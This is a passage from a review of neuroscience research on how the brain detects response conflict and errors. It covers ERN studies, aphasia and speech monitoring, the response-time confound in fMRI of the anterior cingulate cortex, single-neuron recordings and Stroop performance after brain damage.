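The theories differ more clearly in other situations. When people receive feedback that they were wrong, a negative voltage similar to the ERN appears, apparently from the same part of the brain. This can happen even when they have made no response. The reinforcement-learning theory predicts this voltage, while the conflict theory does not explain it. But the reinforcement-learning theory does not predict ACC activity on correct trials with strong competition, which the N2 and many fMRI studies suggest does occur.

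Amphetamine, which increases dopamine, makes the ERN larger, and alcohol makes it smaller. These effects fit the reinforcement-learning theory, but they are only weak evidence against the conflict theory, because a drug that changes how well people process the stimulus should also change how much conflict follows an error. Studies of Parkinson's disease, which damages the dopamine system, have had mixed results.

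A better test would use errors that activate only the wrong response. If the monitor has correctly identified the stimulus on such a trial, the reinforcement-learning theory predicts an ERN and the conflict theory does not. Such trials are hard to find. Scheffers and Coles selected errors on which the muscles for the correct response stayed inactive, and they still found an ERN. This result is consistent with the reinforcement-learning theory, but the conflict model also produces a signal on these trials, because the correct response can be partly active without reaching the level needed to activate the muscles.

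Both theories could also be partly right. Yeung and colleagues suggest that conflict monitoring might detect the error and that reinforcement learning might then use this information to adjust behaviour. Neither theory solves the problem of missing knowledge. A monitor that has learned the wrong value for a response will also miss the error until someone corrects that value.

### Errors in speech

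Speakers often correct themselves, sometimes before they have finished the wrong word. According to the standard explanation, they detect their errors with the same system they use to understand other people's speech. *Brain Structures and Cognitive Abilities Important for the Self-Monitoring of Speech Errors* describes two loops in this account. One checks words the speaker has said aloud, and the other checks inner speech before it becomes audible. The study calls the account parsimonious because it needs no separate system for detecting errors.

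Evidence from people with aphasia, a language impairment caused by brain damage, presents a problem for this explanation. Some understand speech well but miss many of their own errors, while others understand it poorly but notice their errors. *Is comprehension necessary for error detection?* (Nozari, Dell and Schwartz, 2011) proposed that speakers detect errors from conflict between words during production, and tested the idea with a network model of speech and a group of patients with aphasia.

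The network names an object in two steps. First, features of the object's meaning activate words. A cat's features activate "cat" most strongly, but also "dog", because the two animals share features. The network selects the most active word after a fixed number of cycles. Then the selected word activates its speech sounds, and the network selects the most active sound for each position. The strength of the connections in each step determines how often the network makes errors. Researchers can adjust these strengths until the network makes the same kinds of errors as a particular patient.

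Patients' ability to detect their errors correlated strongly with the model's estimates of their production skills, but not significantly with their comprehension. Nozari's explanation in *The dual origin of semantic errors in access deficit*, based on the model, is that weaker connections between meanings and words leave smaller differences in activation between the words. Conflict is then high even when the patient says the right word, so it no longer distinguishes errors from correct responses. Detection depends on the difference in conflict between the two, which can be small in a badly damaged system even when conflict is high.

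Nozari's *Criteria for error detection and repair in aphasia* counts an error as detected if the patient rejects it in any way, as in "dog... no". But a patient may also infer that something was wrong because the examiner did not respond positively, and the coding rules cannot separate these cases from real self-monitoring.

Burgess and Nozari (2022), in *A conflict-based model of speech error repairs in humans*, give a newer version of the network and a simple measure of conflict:

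conflict = ln(1 / |activation of "cat" − activation of "dog"|)

Unlike Hopfield energy, this measure depends only on the difference in activation between the two words, so a tie between weakly active words counts as much as a tie between strongly active ones. A difference of 0.1 gives a conflict of 2.3, and a difference of 0.01 gives 4.6. At the moment the network selected a word, average conflict was 2.6 standard deviations higher on errors than on correct trials. If conflict followed bell curves of equal width for both kinds of trial, this gap would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.97. When the researchers used the difference over the whole selection process instead, the gap was 1.5 standard deviations.

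To simulate corrections, Burgess and Nozari let the network continue for five more cycles after it had selected a word. If another word was then more active, the network replaced its answer. This corrected 76% of errors but also replaced 1.8% of correct words with wrong ones. The network makes errors on about 2% of words, so in 1,000 words it would correct about 15 errors and replace about 18 correct words. They therefore allowed a replacement only if conflict at the time of selection had exceeded a threshold. With one threshold, the network corrected 62% of errors and replaced 0.7% of correct words, or about 12 errors and 7 correct words in 1,000. Real speakers correct roughly 50–65% of their errors, and Burgess and Nozari consider the remaining wrong replacements acceptable.

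The simple model failed to reproduce one human result. When people described short cartoons in an experiment, they made more errors on the second of two related objects, but they also corrected a larger share of those errors. The model corrected a slightly smaller share of errors on the second object (59%) than on the first (62%). Burgess and Nozari could reproduce the human pattern only after they added a control loop that tracks average conflict for each position in the sentence and strengthens the input when that average is high.

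Researchers have drawn different predictions from the conflict theory of speech. *Bilingual language interference initiates error detection* tests whether people who switch between languages correct more of their intrusions from the wrong language, because switching causes more interference. *Testing a conflict-based theory of self-monitoring for speech errors* starts from the opposite expectation, that more conflict overall should make errors harder to distinguish from correct speech. Both predictions can follow from the theory, because extra conflict makes errors easier to detect if it arises mainly on errors, but harder if it also rises on correct words.

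Roelofs (2020), in *Self-Monitoring in Speaking*, still defends the older explanation that speakers monitor their speech through comprehension, and argues that neither the data from patients with aphasia nor the ERN rules it out. Nozari's correlations link error detection to production skill, but they cannot show that the patients used conflict to find their errors.

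## Brain imaging: conflict, response time or expected error?

The first imaging studies to test the theory in people found that the ACC becomes more active when responses compete, even when the person answers correctly. Researchers have since disputed whether this activity is due to conflict itself or to the extra time, risk of error or effort that usually comes with it.

### Competition on correct trials

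The group behind the theory first tested it with brain imaging in 1998. Many researchers thought the ACC compared each response with the correct one, in which case it should be active only on errors. If it responded to conflict instead, it should be active on correct trials too.

Thirteen people saw letters in pairs. They gave one response when an X followed an A and another response to every other pair. A followed by X made up 70% of the trials, so people came to expect an X after an A and to respond to any X as if it had followed an A. Each habit was right 87.5% of the time. On one trial in five, a habit favoured the wrong response, because another letter followed the A or the X followed another letter. People made errors on about 6% of these trials and on less than 2% of the rest. To get more errors, the researchers also ran blocks with 90% of the letters' pixels removed. The error rate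 was 29.8% in these blocks and 2.5% with clear letters.

The researchers examined an ACC region of 39 voxels. Of these, 23 were more active on errors and 11 were more active on correct trials with strong competition. These counts each include the 10 voxels that showed both effects. Parts of the lateral prefrontal cortex, on the outer side of the frontal lobe, were also more active on errors, but competition on correct trials had no reliable effect there.

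The researchers concluded that the ACC detects conditions in which errors are likely, rather than the errors themselves. That conclusion fits more than one theory, because the trials with strong competition were also the ones with three to four times the usual error rate. The activity could therefore reflect the risk of an error without the ACC measuring competition. The comparison was also small, since each person saw only 50 pairs of clear letters, about ten of which involved strong competition.

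### Conflict or control

The ACC might also be active on such trials because it exerts the control they require. To separate the two explanations, researchers need trials with strong control and low conflict, or with weak control and high conflict.

Conflict adaptation can separate conflict from selection. An incongruent flanker trial involves stronger selection of the target and less conflict when it follows another incongruent trial than when it follows a congruent one. *Conflict monitoring versus selection-for-action in anterior cingulate cortex* (1999) used this contrast and found more ACC activity when conflict was high and selection was weak. If the ACC did the selecting, it should have been more active when selection was strong.

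Carter and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with the Stroop task in *Parsing executive processes* (2000). The ACC responded more to incongruent trials when they were rare and people were therefore less prepared for them. Carter and colleagues inferred that the ACC evaluates how processing is going and that other regions make the adjustments.

In *Anterior cingulate conflict monitoring and adjustments in control* (2004), Kerns and colleagues reported that ACC activity on conflict trials in the Stroop task predicted greater prefrontal activity and changes in behaviour afterwards. They controlled for repeated stimuli, which can imitate conflict adaptation. This is the closest that the early imaging work came to showing the control loop in operation, but it doesn't prove that the ACC activity caused the later changes. Someone whose attention lapses on one trial may respond slowly, notice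 the lapse and concentrate on the next trial, whether or not the ACC plays any part in the recovery.

All three experiments also share a weakness, because the conditions that increase conflict also make people slower on incongruent trials.

### Why a slow trial raises the MRI signal

Blood flow changes slowly, so the scanner records something close to the total activity on a one-second trial. Suppose a region is active at a constant level from the moment a stimulus appears until the person responds. If one response takes 0.8 seconds and another takes 1.0, the second trial contains 25% more activity, and its signal will peak about 25% higher. The extra activity need not involve conflict. *Interpreting response time effects in functional imaging studies* explains that two conditions can differ in a scan because one takes longer to process, even if the brain does the same thing in both.

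*BOLD Correlates of Trial-by-Trial Reaction Time Variability in Gray and White Matter* (Yarkoni, Barch and colleagues, 2009) analysed five fMRI datasets from a range of tasks and found that activity in lateral and medial frontal regions increased with response time.

In 2011, Grinband and colleagues used this observation to argue against the conflict theory. They had one group perform a Stroop task and then selected trials by response time. When congruent and incongruent trials took equally long, the difference in ACC activity disappeared. Slow congruent trials produced more activity than fast incongruent ones. A second group watched a flashing checkerboard and pressed a button when it vanished. The longer the checkerboard stayed on the screen, the more active the ACC was, although there was only one response to make.

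Yeung, Cohen and Botvinick replied in *Errors of interpretation and modeling* that the argument assumes more conflict on every incongruent trial than on any congruent one, which the theory does not. People may be slow on a congruent trial because their attention slipped or because they began to prepare the wrong response, and either would cause conflict. They can be fast on an incongruent trial because they successfully ignored the word. Trials matched for response time may therefore also be matched for conflict, in which case the theory predicts no difference in brain activity.

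Grinband and colleagues replied that this makes "conflict" mean anything that slows a response. Removing the effect of response time does remove part of the effect of conflict if conflict delays responses. But if every delay counts as evidence of conflict, no result from a Stroop task could count against the theory. Researchers therefore needed a task in which response times vary but responses do not compete.

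### A task with one possible response

In *The Congruency Effect in the Posterior Medial Frontal Cortex* (Weissman and Carp, 2013), 24 adults performed two tasks in the scanner. In the first, they saw three digits and pressed one of three buttons to report which digit differed from the others. In the congruent display "020", the zeros have no button and the 2 is in the second position. In the incongruent display "211", the right answer is also 2, but the 1s match a different button and the 2 is in the first position. People took 661 milliseconds on congruent trials and 858 on incongruent ones. In the second task, they pressed the same button every time a pentagon appeared, which took 376 milliseconds on average.

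Weissman and Carp measured activity in an area that includes the dorsal ACC and the cortex just above it. Slower responses went with more activity in both tasks, and the slopes of the two relationships did not differ reliably. The researchers then estimated how active the area would have been on congruent trials if people had taken as long as on incongruent ones:

adjusted activity = activity on congruent trials + slope × (858 − 661 milliseconds)

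The slope, which is the increase in activity per millisecond, can be estimated from either the congruent trials or the pentagon task. With no adjustment, the difference between incongruent and congruent trials had a t value of 7.68. The t value is the size of an effect relative to its uncertainty, and values above about 2.07 were reliable in this experiment. Adjusting with the slope from the congruent trials reduced the t value to 1.87, and adjusting with the slope from the pentagon task reduced it to −0.71.

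Supporters of the conflict theory can attribute the first result to conflict on slow congruent trials. The second result is a serious problem for the theory because there is no rival button to press when a pentagon appears. Weissman and Carp reject the idea that some other conflict is involved, perhaps between responding and daydreaming, because it would make the theory almost impossible to refute. They suggest instead that the signal reflects sustained attention, arousal, effort or several such processes together.

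The size of the adjustment is less certain than its direction. A slope measured at response times around 376 milliseconds may not apply to the much slower range between 661 and 858 milliseconds. In two other frontal areas, the adjustment from the pentagon task left significantly more activity on congruent trials than on incongruent ones. It is hard to see why easier trials would need more activity there, so the adjustment may have been too large. When Weissman and Carp repeated the analysis at the place where the original difference was strongest, the difference remained reliable after the adjustment based on congruent trials (t = 2.53) and disappeared only with the slope from the pentagon task. They acknowledge that choosing that place favours finding a difference.

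### Eye movements to the wrong side

*Brain Activations Related to Saccadic Response Conflict* (Beldzik, Domagalik and colleagues, 2015) later reported an effect of conflict that response time could not explain. In the experiment, 23 women saw a cue on the left or right, then made a rapid eye movement to a target. The target was usually on the same side as the cue, but on about a fifth of the trials with a cue it was on the opposite side, so the women had to cancel the movement they had prepared. They took 164 milliseconds to respond when the sides matched and 185 when they did not.

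Incongruent trials produced more activity in several regions, including the pre-supplementary motor area (preSMA), which lies just above the dorsal ACC and helps people switch from one planned movement to another. The difference remained when the researchers selected trials with nearly equal response times (166 and 167 milliseconds), and even when they compared fast incongruent trials (147 milliseconds) with slow congruent ones (196 milliseconds). If time on task explained the activity, the slow congruent trials should have produced more of it, as they did in the Stroop data of Grinband and colleagues.

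A second analysis, which adjusted for response time in the same way as Weissman and Carp, was not significant after correction for the number of places tested (p = 0.12). Beldzik and colleagues consider the selection of trials conclusive, but they applied it only to regions that had already shown a difference, which makes a positive result more likely. It is also unclear whether the difference reflects conflict. Incongruent trials in this task are rare and therefore surprising, and they require extra steps, since the person must stop one movement and redirect attention to the other side.

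Beldzik and colleagues proposed a compromise in which the time-on-task objection applies to the ACC but not to the preSMA. Testing this requires measuring both regions in the same people.

### The Stroop and Simon tasks with EEG in the scanner

Beldzik and Ullsperger (2024), in *A thin line between conflict and reaction time effects*, analysed such an experiment. Thirty-seven people performed a Stroop task in Polish and a Simon task during simultaneous fMRI and EEG recording. In both tasks, participants pressed one of four buttons to report a colour. In the Simon task, they reported the colour of a dot on the left or right of the screen, and trials were incongruent when the dot was on the opposite side from the hand that had to respond. Incongruent trials made up half of some blocks and 20% of others.

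The analysis covered 35 of the 37 people, because the EEG of the other two lacked midfrontal theta, a rhythm of four to eight cycles per second over the front and middle of the scalp. Many researchers regard this rhythm as a sign of conflict, and there has been a similar dispute about it. Scherbaum and Dshemuchadse showed in a simulation that a theta wave of constant strength yields more total energy when it lasts longer. In reply, Cohen and Nigbur reanalysed real trials whose response times fell within the same 50 milliseconds, and still found a difference between incongruent and congruent trials.

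The participants took 641 milliseconds to respond on congruent trials and 728 on incongruent ones, and all three signals were stronger on incongruent trials. Beldzik and Ullsperger then selected trials so that both kinds averaged 674 milliseconds. They also grouped the trials by response time and compared congruent and incongruent trials within each group. The table shows how the signals differed.

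| Signal | Average response times equal | Compared within each speed group | Smaller effect after an incongruent trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dorsal ACC (fMRI) | No difference at the peak | No consistent difference | Not reliable |
| PreSMA (fMRI) | Stronger on incongruent trials | Stronger on incongruent trials in every group | Yes |
| Midfrontal theta (EEG) | Stronger on incongruent trials | Stronger only in the fastest group | Not reliable |

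Activity in the preSMA comes closest to the pattern that the conflict theory attributes to the ACC. In a statistical model that accounted for response time, preSMA activity was 0.13 standard deviations higher on incongruent than on congruent trials when the previous trial was congruent, but only 0.04 higher when the previous trial was incongruent. Behavioural interference also fell, from 91 to 75 milliseconds.

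Beldzik and Ullsperger use the preSMA result against the reply by Yeung, Cohen and Botvinick. They ask why, if fast incongruent trials are fast because they cause little conflict, the preSMA is still more active on them than on equally fast congruent trials. That is a fair question, but response time need not capture all the conflict on a trial, and the theory could allow responses to compete more on one of two trials that take equally long. Read this way, the result counts more against where the theory located conflict monitoring than against the idea that the brain monitors conflict.

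Neither side had predicted the results in the dorsal ACC. In blocks where half of the trials were incongruent, its activity was 0.09 standard deviations higher on incongruent trials, even with response time in the model. In blocks where incongruent trials were rare, this difference fell to 0.01, while interference in response times rose from about 65 milliseconds to about 101. The ACC result also contradicts the experiment by Carter and colleagues, in which rare incongruent trials produced the most ACC activity.

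The difference shrank in those blocks because activity on congruent trials was higher, while activity on incongruent trials stayed about the same. Beldzik and Ullsperger suggest that people were anticipating the next incongruent trial, and that the ACC registers violated expectations. The first idea is plausible, but the second is harder to accept because congruent trials were four times as common as incongruent ones in these blocks and should not have been surprising.

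Several limitations weaken the study's case for assigning conflict to one region. The analysis could not separate the preSMA from two areas on the sides of the frontal lobe that were active with it, so the result applies to all three. The statistical models used the moment when the difference between congruent and incongruent trials was largest, which favours finding an effect. The quality of EEG recorded inside a scanner is also poor, which may explain some of the negative results for theta.

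The proposed division between the regions does not fully fit the earlier data either. Weissman and Carp centred their main measurement 46 millimetres above the standard reference point in the brain. In the 2024 study, the preSMA signal was centred at 50 millimetres and the ACC signal at 33. Weissman and Carp's site, where they found that time could explain the whole difference, was closer to the preSMA signal than to the ACC signal in all three dimensions.

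The effects are also tiny on single trials. If preSMA activity on congruent and incongruent trials followed two bell curves of equal width, a difference of 0.13 standard deviations would give an AUROC of about 0.54 for telling the trials apart. Much of the variation is scanner noise, so neurons in the region could carry a far clearer signal. But an fMRI reading from a single trial would be almost useless for detecting conflict, and the study didn't test error detection, because Beldzik and Ullsperger analysed only correct responses.

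In *Neural cascade of conflict processing*, McKay, van den Berg and Woldorff (2017) addressed the objection with EEG alone and also concluded that time on task did not fully explain the effects of incongruent trials. Given all the evidence, response time probably does not explain every difference between congruent and incongruent trials. But response time does explain much of the difference in and around the dorsal ACC, the region for which researchers first proposed the theory.

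### Expected errors and surprising outcomes

Another explanation, which Brown and Braver proposed in 2005, is that the ACC learns how often errors occur in a given situation and becomes more active when an error is likely. They trained people on a task in which one colour cue came with frequent errors and another with few. The ACC came to respond more to the first cue, even on trials without an error or a conflict. This account could explain the results of the 1998 experiment, because the trials with strong competition also had more errors.

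Conflict and the likelihood of an error usually increase together, but they can move in opposite directions when response speed varies. In simulations by Yeung and Nieuwenhuis (*Dissociating response conflict and error likelihood in anterior cingulate cortex*), fast responses had little conflict but a high risk of error, while slow responses had more conflict and a lower risk. When noise triggers a very early response, the competing response has barely become active. On a slow trial, the two responses compete for longer, and the correct one has time to win.

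Yeung and Nieuwenhuis then recorded EEG from people and used the N2, a negative voltage that comes before the response, as a measure of ACC activity. The N2 followed the predicted level of conflict and was smaller on trials where errors were more likely. This is evidence against the error-likelihood account, but Brown and Braver's idea concerns risks that people learn to associate with a situation. The ACC might learn that a certain cue signals a high risk of error without tracking how that risk changes with response speed. The test also can't separate conflict from response time, because conflict is higher on slow trials.

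Given this result, conflict measured before the response would be lowest on hasty trials, where errors are most common, and highest on trials where the person has taken long enough to get the answer right. An alarm that went off at high conflict would therefore predict errors worse than chance in this setting.

In 2011, Alexander and Brown replaced the prediction of errors with a more general prediction of outcomes. In their model, the medial frontal cortex learns which outcomes usually follow an action and becomes more active when an expected outcome does not occur. An error normally produces a strong signal because people expect to be right. An incongruent stimulus also produces one because it leads to predictions of the outcomes of two responses, and only one can occur.

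The model can also explain the effects of response time. When a response takes longer than usual, its expected outcome is late, and activity rises while the outcome is missing. This would apply to a slow response to a pentagon as well as to a slow Stroop answer, so the model can account for the result that was hardest for the conflict theory to explain.

It also predicts, unlike any account in which the ACC simply marks errors, that the ACC will respond more to correct responses than to errors when errors are the more likely outcome. If surprise is one minus the probability of what happened, then for someone who makes errors on 5% of trials, an error has a surprise of 0.95 and a correct response 0.05. If the task is so hard that errors occur on 70% of trials, the values become 0.3 and 0.7, so the correct response is more surprising. Jessup, Busemeyer and Brown reported in 2010 that the difference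 in ACC activity between errors and correct responses reverses when errors are likely. A surprise signal can therefore serve as an error detector only for someone who is usually right.

### The value of control

Two of the researchers who developed the conflict theory later made conflict one part of a broader account. Shenhav, Botvinick and Cohen (2013), in *The expected value of control*, start from the observation that mental effort has a cost. People avoid demanding tasks and will give up some reward to escape them. The brain therefore has to decide whether more control is worth the effort. Shenhav, Botvinick and Cohen propose that the dorsal ACC estimates the following quantity:

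EVC(signal, state) = Σᵢ Pr(outcomeᵢ | signal, state) × Value(outcomeᵢ) − Cost(signal)

EVC stands for the expected value of control. The control signal specifies which task to support and how strongly. The state covers the person's surroundings and motivation, and the difficulty of the task. The formula multiplies the probability of each possible outcome by its value, adds up the results and subtracts the cost of control.

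Suppose a correct Stroop answer earns 10 points and an error earns none. Weak control gives 80% accuracy but deducts 1 point, moderate control gives 95% but deducts 2, and strong control gives 98% but deducts 4. The expected values are 7, 7.5 and 5.8, so moderate control is best. If the stimuli stay the same but a correct answer earns only 4 points, the values become 2.2, 1.8 and about −0.1, so weak control is best even though it leads to more errors.

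In this account, conflict is one kind of information about the current state. Like slow responses, errors, negative feedback and pain, it can indicate that the level of control is too low. The ACC combines such information and selects a level of control, which the lateral prefrontal cortex then puts into effect. In the older theory, the ACC signaled conflict but did not select the level of control.

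This breadth helps explain why the region is active in so many experiments, but it makes the account hard to refute. Conflict, delay, expected errors and effort can all change the expected value of control, so most of the findings described above are compatible with it. The best tests would vary the reward or the effort required while keeping the stimuli and response times constant. If the account is right, ACC activity is also a poor guide to how likely an error is, because the same probability of error can justify a lot of control when mistakes are serious and very little when they are minor.

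### Errors, timing and cause

In imaging studies, the dorsal ACC is active on many correct trials as well as on errors, so it can't be a detector that responds only to errors. Its activity was also higher when selection of the target was weaker, so selecting the target is unlikely to be its only function. It is much harder to tell whether the activity reflects conflict, response time, surprise or the value of control, because these usually change together. Statistics alone can't determine whether a slower response is a confound or an effect of conflict, so progress has come mainly from tasks that separate the factors.

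Some evidence suggests that errors add activity that response time doesn't explain. Carp, Kim and colleagues reported in 2010 that response time explained the difference in medial frontal activity between congruent and incongruent trials, but not the difference between errors and correct responses. Midfrontal theta is also stronger on errors than on correct trials with the same response time. But Weissman and Carp note that the extra activity could reflect what happens just after a mistake, when people redirect their attention or feel annoyed. Because fMRI is so slow, it also can't show that the activity came early enough to warn of the error.

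Imaging also can't show that the ACC's activity is necessary for control. In the experiment by Kerns and colleagues, the activity that predicted later adjustments could have caused them or been a by-product of processing elsewhere. If people with ACC damage still adjusted normally after conflict, the ACC could not be essential to the loop, however well its activity predicted adjustments in healthy people.

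## Single-neuron recordings and brain damage

Neurological patients can provide two kinds of evidence that scans of healthy people cannot. Some have electrodes implanted in the medial frontal cortex for medical reasons, and these record the activity of single neurons to the millisecond. Others have lost part of the region to a stroke, a tumour or surgery, so researchers can test what they still do normally without it.

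### Neurons that respond to errors

Surgeons implant electrodes in some people with epilepsy to find out where their seizures begin. *Representations of action monitoring and cognitive control by single neurons* (Fu, 2019) reports recordings from 29 such patients who did a Stroop task by pressing buttons. Fine wires on the electrodes picked up signals from 1,171 neurons, 618 in the dorsal ACC and 553 in the preSMA. The patients were not told whether they were right until one second after each response.

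Many neurons signalled errors before this feedback. In sessions with at least seven errors, 34% of the ACC neurons (134 of 399) and 46% of the preSMA neurons (198 of 431) fired differently after errors than after correct responses. About two thirds of these error neurons fired more after errors, and the rest fired less. The difference was largest before the feedback. On error trials, the error neurons' firing did not vary with response time and was about the same for congruent and incongruent stimuli. Time on task therefore does not explain their firing, although it explains much of the imaging data.

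Error neurons in the preSMA began to distinguish errors from correct responses a median of 110 milliseconds after the button press, compared with 165 milliseconds in the ACC. Larger contacts on the same electrodes recorded the ERN inside the brain, where it peaked after 100 milliseconds in the preSMA and 140 in the ACC. The neurons that fire more after errors were also more active on trials with a larger ERN. In *Neurophysiological mechanisms of error monitoring in human and non-human primates*, Fu, Sajad and colleagues (2023) conclude that the two areas generate the ERN jointly. This means that the researchers who placed its source in the ACC in 1994 were only partly right.

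The ERN was also larger after faster errors. Fu suggests that this increase reflects a violated prediction, but it also fits the conflict theory, because more processing remains to be done after a hasty response.

Single neurons are weak error detectors. The error neurons had an average AUROC of 0.61 in the ACC and 0.60 in the preSMA. If their firing followed bell curves of equal width and they varied independently, 20 of them combined would have an AUROC of about 0.89. This estimate is optimistic, because neighbouring neurons share some of their variation and Fu selected these neurons for their response to errors. The signal also comes after the button press, too late to prevent the error.

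The error signal could still influence the next trial. Neither the size of the ERN nor the firing of the error neurons predicted how much a patient slowed down after an error, but patients slowed down more after errors for which the two were more closely correlated in the ACC. Fu also found 104 neurons whose firing on one trial depended on whether the previous response had been wrong. For those in the ACC, activity around the time of the next stimulus predicted how much patients slowed down.

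### Neurons that respond to conflict

Fewer neurons responded to conflict. In the ACC, 84 neurons (14%) fired differently on incongruent and congruent trials, and the difference peaked about 500 milliseconds after the stimulus appeared. These neurons formed two groups with opposite responses, one of which (41 neurons) was only slightly larger than expected by chance (p = 0.03). In the preSMA, 54 neurons (10%) responded to conflict.

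Fu used these neurons to test the conflict theory's explanation of the ERN. If the brain detects an error because the right response becomes active alongside the wrong one, error neurons should also respond when an incongruent stimulus activates two responses. As a group, the error neurons did not respond to such stimuli. In the ACC, 81% of them were not conflict neurons, nor were 87% in the preSMA, and the overlap was no greater than chance.

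This counts against a single monitor that measures the same quantity before and after the response. Separate groups of neurons could still measure conflict at different times, and there is some evidence that they do. According to Fu and colleagues, some neurons signal conflict while a person is choosing a response, and others signal that there was conflict after a correct response. A pattern of firing that identifies conflict in one period does not identify it in the other. Since fMRI cannot separate the two periods, a correlation between ACC activity and later adjustments could reflect activity in either.

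Fu and colleagues propose instead that the brain detects errors by comparing a copy of the command it sent to the muscles with a prediction of the action that fits the goal. This requires the brain to work out the right action, a requirement the conflict theory was meant to avoid. The comparison also still misses errors that come from wrong knowledge.

During the first 500 milliseconds after an incongruent stimulus, the conflict neurons in both areas fired differently on trials that ended in an error than on those that ended in a correct response. Fu obtained similar results after adjusting for response time, and interprets the difference as a sign of how much control was in place. The difference comes close to a warning before the error, but it is an average over many trials, and Fu does not report how well it would predict a single error.

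### Whether different kinds of conflict share a code

If the brain has a general conflict monitor, its signal should look similar in different tasks. In 2022, Fu and colleagues published recordings of medial frontal neurons from patients who did two tasks that together involved three kinds of conflict. One was the Stroop task, and the other used displays of three digits, like those in Weissman and Carp's experiment, in which the target's position and the digits beside it could each suggest the wrong button. The researchers found patterns of activity across many neurons that represented conflict, errors and the expected need for control, and these patterns generalised from one task to the other.

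To test whether a conflict signal generalises from one task to another, researchers train a classifier to tell conflict trials from other trials in the first task, using the firing of all the recorded neurons, and then apply it to the second task without retraining. The signal generalises if the classifier still does better than chance, which means some part of the firing pattern is common to both tasks. The classifier does not have to work equally well in both, and individual neurons can still respond to conflict in only one of them.

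The expected need for control is an estimate, based on recent trials, of how likely the next trial is to involve conflict. Fu and colleagues report that neurons encoding this estimate change their activity after each trial in proportion to the conflict on it. The estimate also predicts response times and the likelihood of an error, and it explains response times better than the previous trial alone does. The estimate resembles the gradually changing level of control in the equation by Botvinick and colleagues. These findings are probably the best evidence from single neurons that something like the proposed loop exists.

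A classifier could also transfer between tasks because conflict trials are slower and more arousing in most tasks, and either factor could produce a shared pattern of neural activity. Fu and colleagues argue that general arousal does not explain the transfer, because the neurons represent the probabilities of two kinds of conflict separately when both occur in the same task. This does not rule out a contribution from response time.

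In *Multiple partially overlapping neural modules orchestrate conflict processing*, Sabo, Varlet and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on EEG recordings from a much larger group of 507 people, who did a Stroop task, a Simon task and a task in which they had to notice a change in brightness. The classifiers recognised conflict reliably within each task, but only some of them worked on another task. Sabo and colleagues conclude that different kinds of conflict use partly overlapping mechanisms. However, the Stroop recordings were made on a different day with a different EEG system, which may have made transfer to and from that task harder.

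In a 2020 analysis of neurons in the human dorsal ACC, Ebitz and colleagues argued instead that conflict amplifies information about the task and does not activate a dedicated alarm. For example, the combined activity of many neurons might be +1 when the correct response is "left" and −1 when it is "right". An alarm would leave these values unchanged and add the same separate signal on every conflict trial. Amplification would change them to +1.5 and −1.5. In both cases the neurons are more active when there is conflict, so researchers could not tell the two apart from a brain scan.

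What the signal could be used for depends on which of these interpretations is correct. If the ACC represents the correct response more strongly under conflict, high activity may mean that control is working, which gives little reason to expect an error. But amplification alone does not easily explain why a classifier trained on one task works on another, because the amplified information differs between tasks. Both effects may occur in the same region.

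### Conflict signals outside the ACC

Conflict also changes activity in other parts of the brain. *Cascade of neural processing orchestrates cognitive control in human frontal cortex* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2016) reports recordings from 15 people with epilepsy who did a Stroop task aloud. The electrodes measured the combined activity of many neurons, not single cells. Of 469 electrodes in the frontal lobe, 51 recorded different activity on incongruent and congruent trials, when chance would produce about four. These 51 were in the ACC, other medial frontal cortex, the lateral prefrontal cortex and the orbitofrontal cortex, which lies above the eyes.

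The difference appeared first in the ACC, which is expected if the ACC detects conflict and alerts other regions. It was also smaller on incongruent trials that followed another incongruent trial. When the patients read the same words instead of naming the ink, only three electrodes responded to the mismatch, so the signal depended on the task and not just on how the stimulus looked. But activity was also higher on slower incongruent trials, so time on task may explain part of the difference. The ACC could also respond first without driving the other regions.

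More recent studies have found conflict signals further from the ACC. *Theta and beta power in the subthalamic nucleus responds to conflict* (2025) reports that theta activity increases during conflict in the upper part of the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure deep in the brain that helps hold back movements. In *Conflict detection and resolution in macaque frontal eye fields*, Yao and Vanduffel (2024) recorded neurons in two monkeys' frontal eye fields, which help control eye movements. These neurons responded to conflict about 100 milliseconds after the cue that caused it, and 20 to 30 milliseconds after their first response to the cue. Neurons that encoded the target showed a different time course from those that encoded the distractor. Conflict may therefore be detectable wherever two options compete, whether or not a separate brain system monitors it.

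### Stroop performance after brain damage

If the ACC is necessary for dealing with conflict, people with damage to it should do badly on the Stroop task. This is hard to test because strokes, the main source of such data, rarely affect the inner surface of the frontal lobe. In *Cognitive control & the anterior cingulate cortex*, Cipolotti, Mole and colleagues (2024) studied an unusually large sample of 176 patients with damage on one side of the brain from a stroke or a tumour. The damage was mainly in the frontal lobe in 102 patients and further back in 74.

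The patients had two minutes to name the ink colours on a sheet of 112 colour words, each printed in a colour that didn't match the word. Those with damage to the left frontal lobe named fewer correctly than healthy people did, and fewer than patients with damage to the right frontal lobe or further back in the brain.

Finding the critical area within the frontal lobe is harder, because a stroke often destroys much of the territory that one blood vessel supplies. An area that plays no part in the task can then appear important because patients who lose it usually also lose a neighbouring area that does matter.

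To deal with this, Cipolotti and colleagues divided the brain into cubes four millimetres across and linked two cubes if the same patient had damage in both. Each link had one weight for the number of patients with damage in both cubes and another that was higher if those patients had low Stroop scores. A statistical model then grouped the cubes while keeping the two weights separate, which showed where poor performance went beyond what the pattern of damage could explain. The resulting map covered parts of the outer side of the left frontal and temporal lobes but did not include the ACC.

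The researchers also tested directly whether information about the ACC helped to predict a patient's score. Using a database of 13,459 imaging studies, they defined the ACC region as the area on the brain's inner surface where activity is associated with the term "Stroop". They then compared three models using the Widely Applicable Information Criterion (WAIC), which takes into account both fit and complexity. Lower values are better.

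| Damage used to predict the Stroop score | WAIC |
|---|---|
| Left lateral areas from the map | 6.37 |
| ACC region | 12.16 |
| Both | 13.27 |

The first comparison somewhat favors the left lateral areas, because the researchers had used the same Stroop scores to find them. In the third model, which is more informative, adding the ACC to the lateral areas made the result worse, so the researchers learned nothing useful from ACC damage that they did not already know from the lateral damage.

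A result like this could also occur if too few patients had medial damage. To check this, Cipolotti and colleagues applied the same method to a test in which people say as many words beginning with S as they can. Performance on this test did depend on medial areas, including part of the ACC region, so the method could detect effects of medial damage in these patients. It might still miss an effect much weaker than the one on word production.

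### Smaller studies that found an effect

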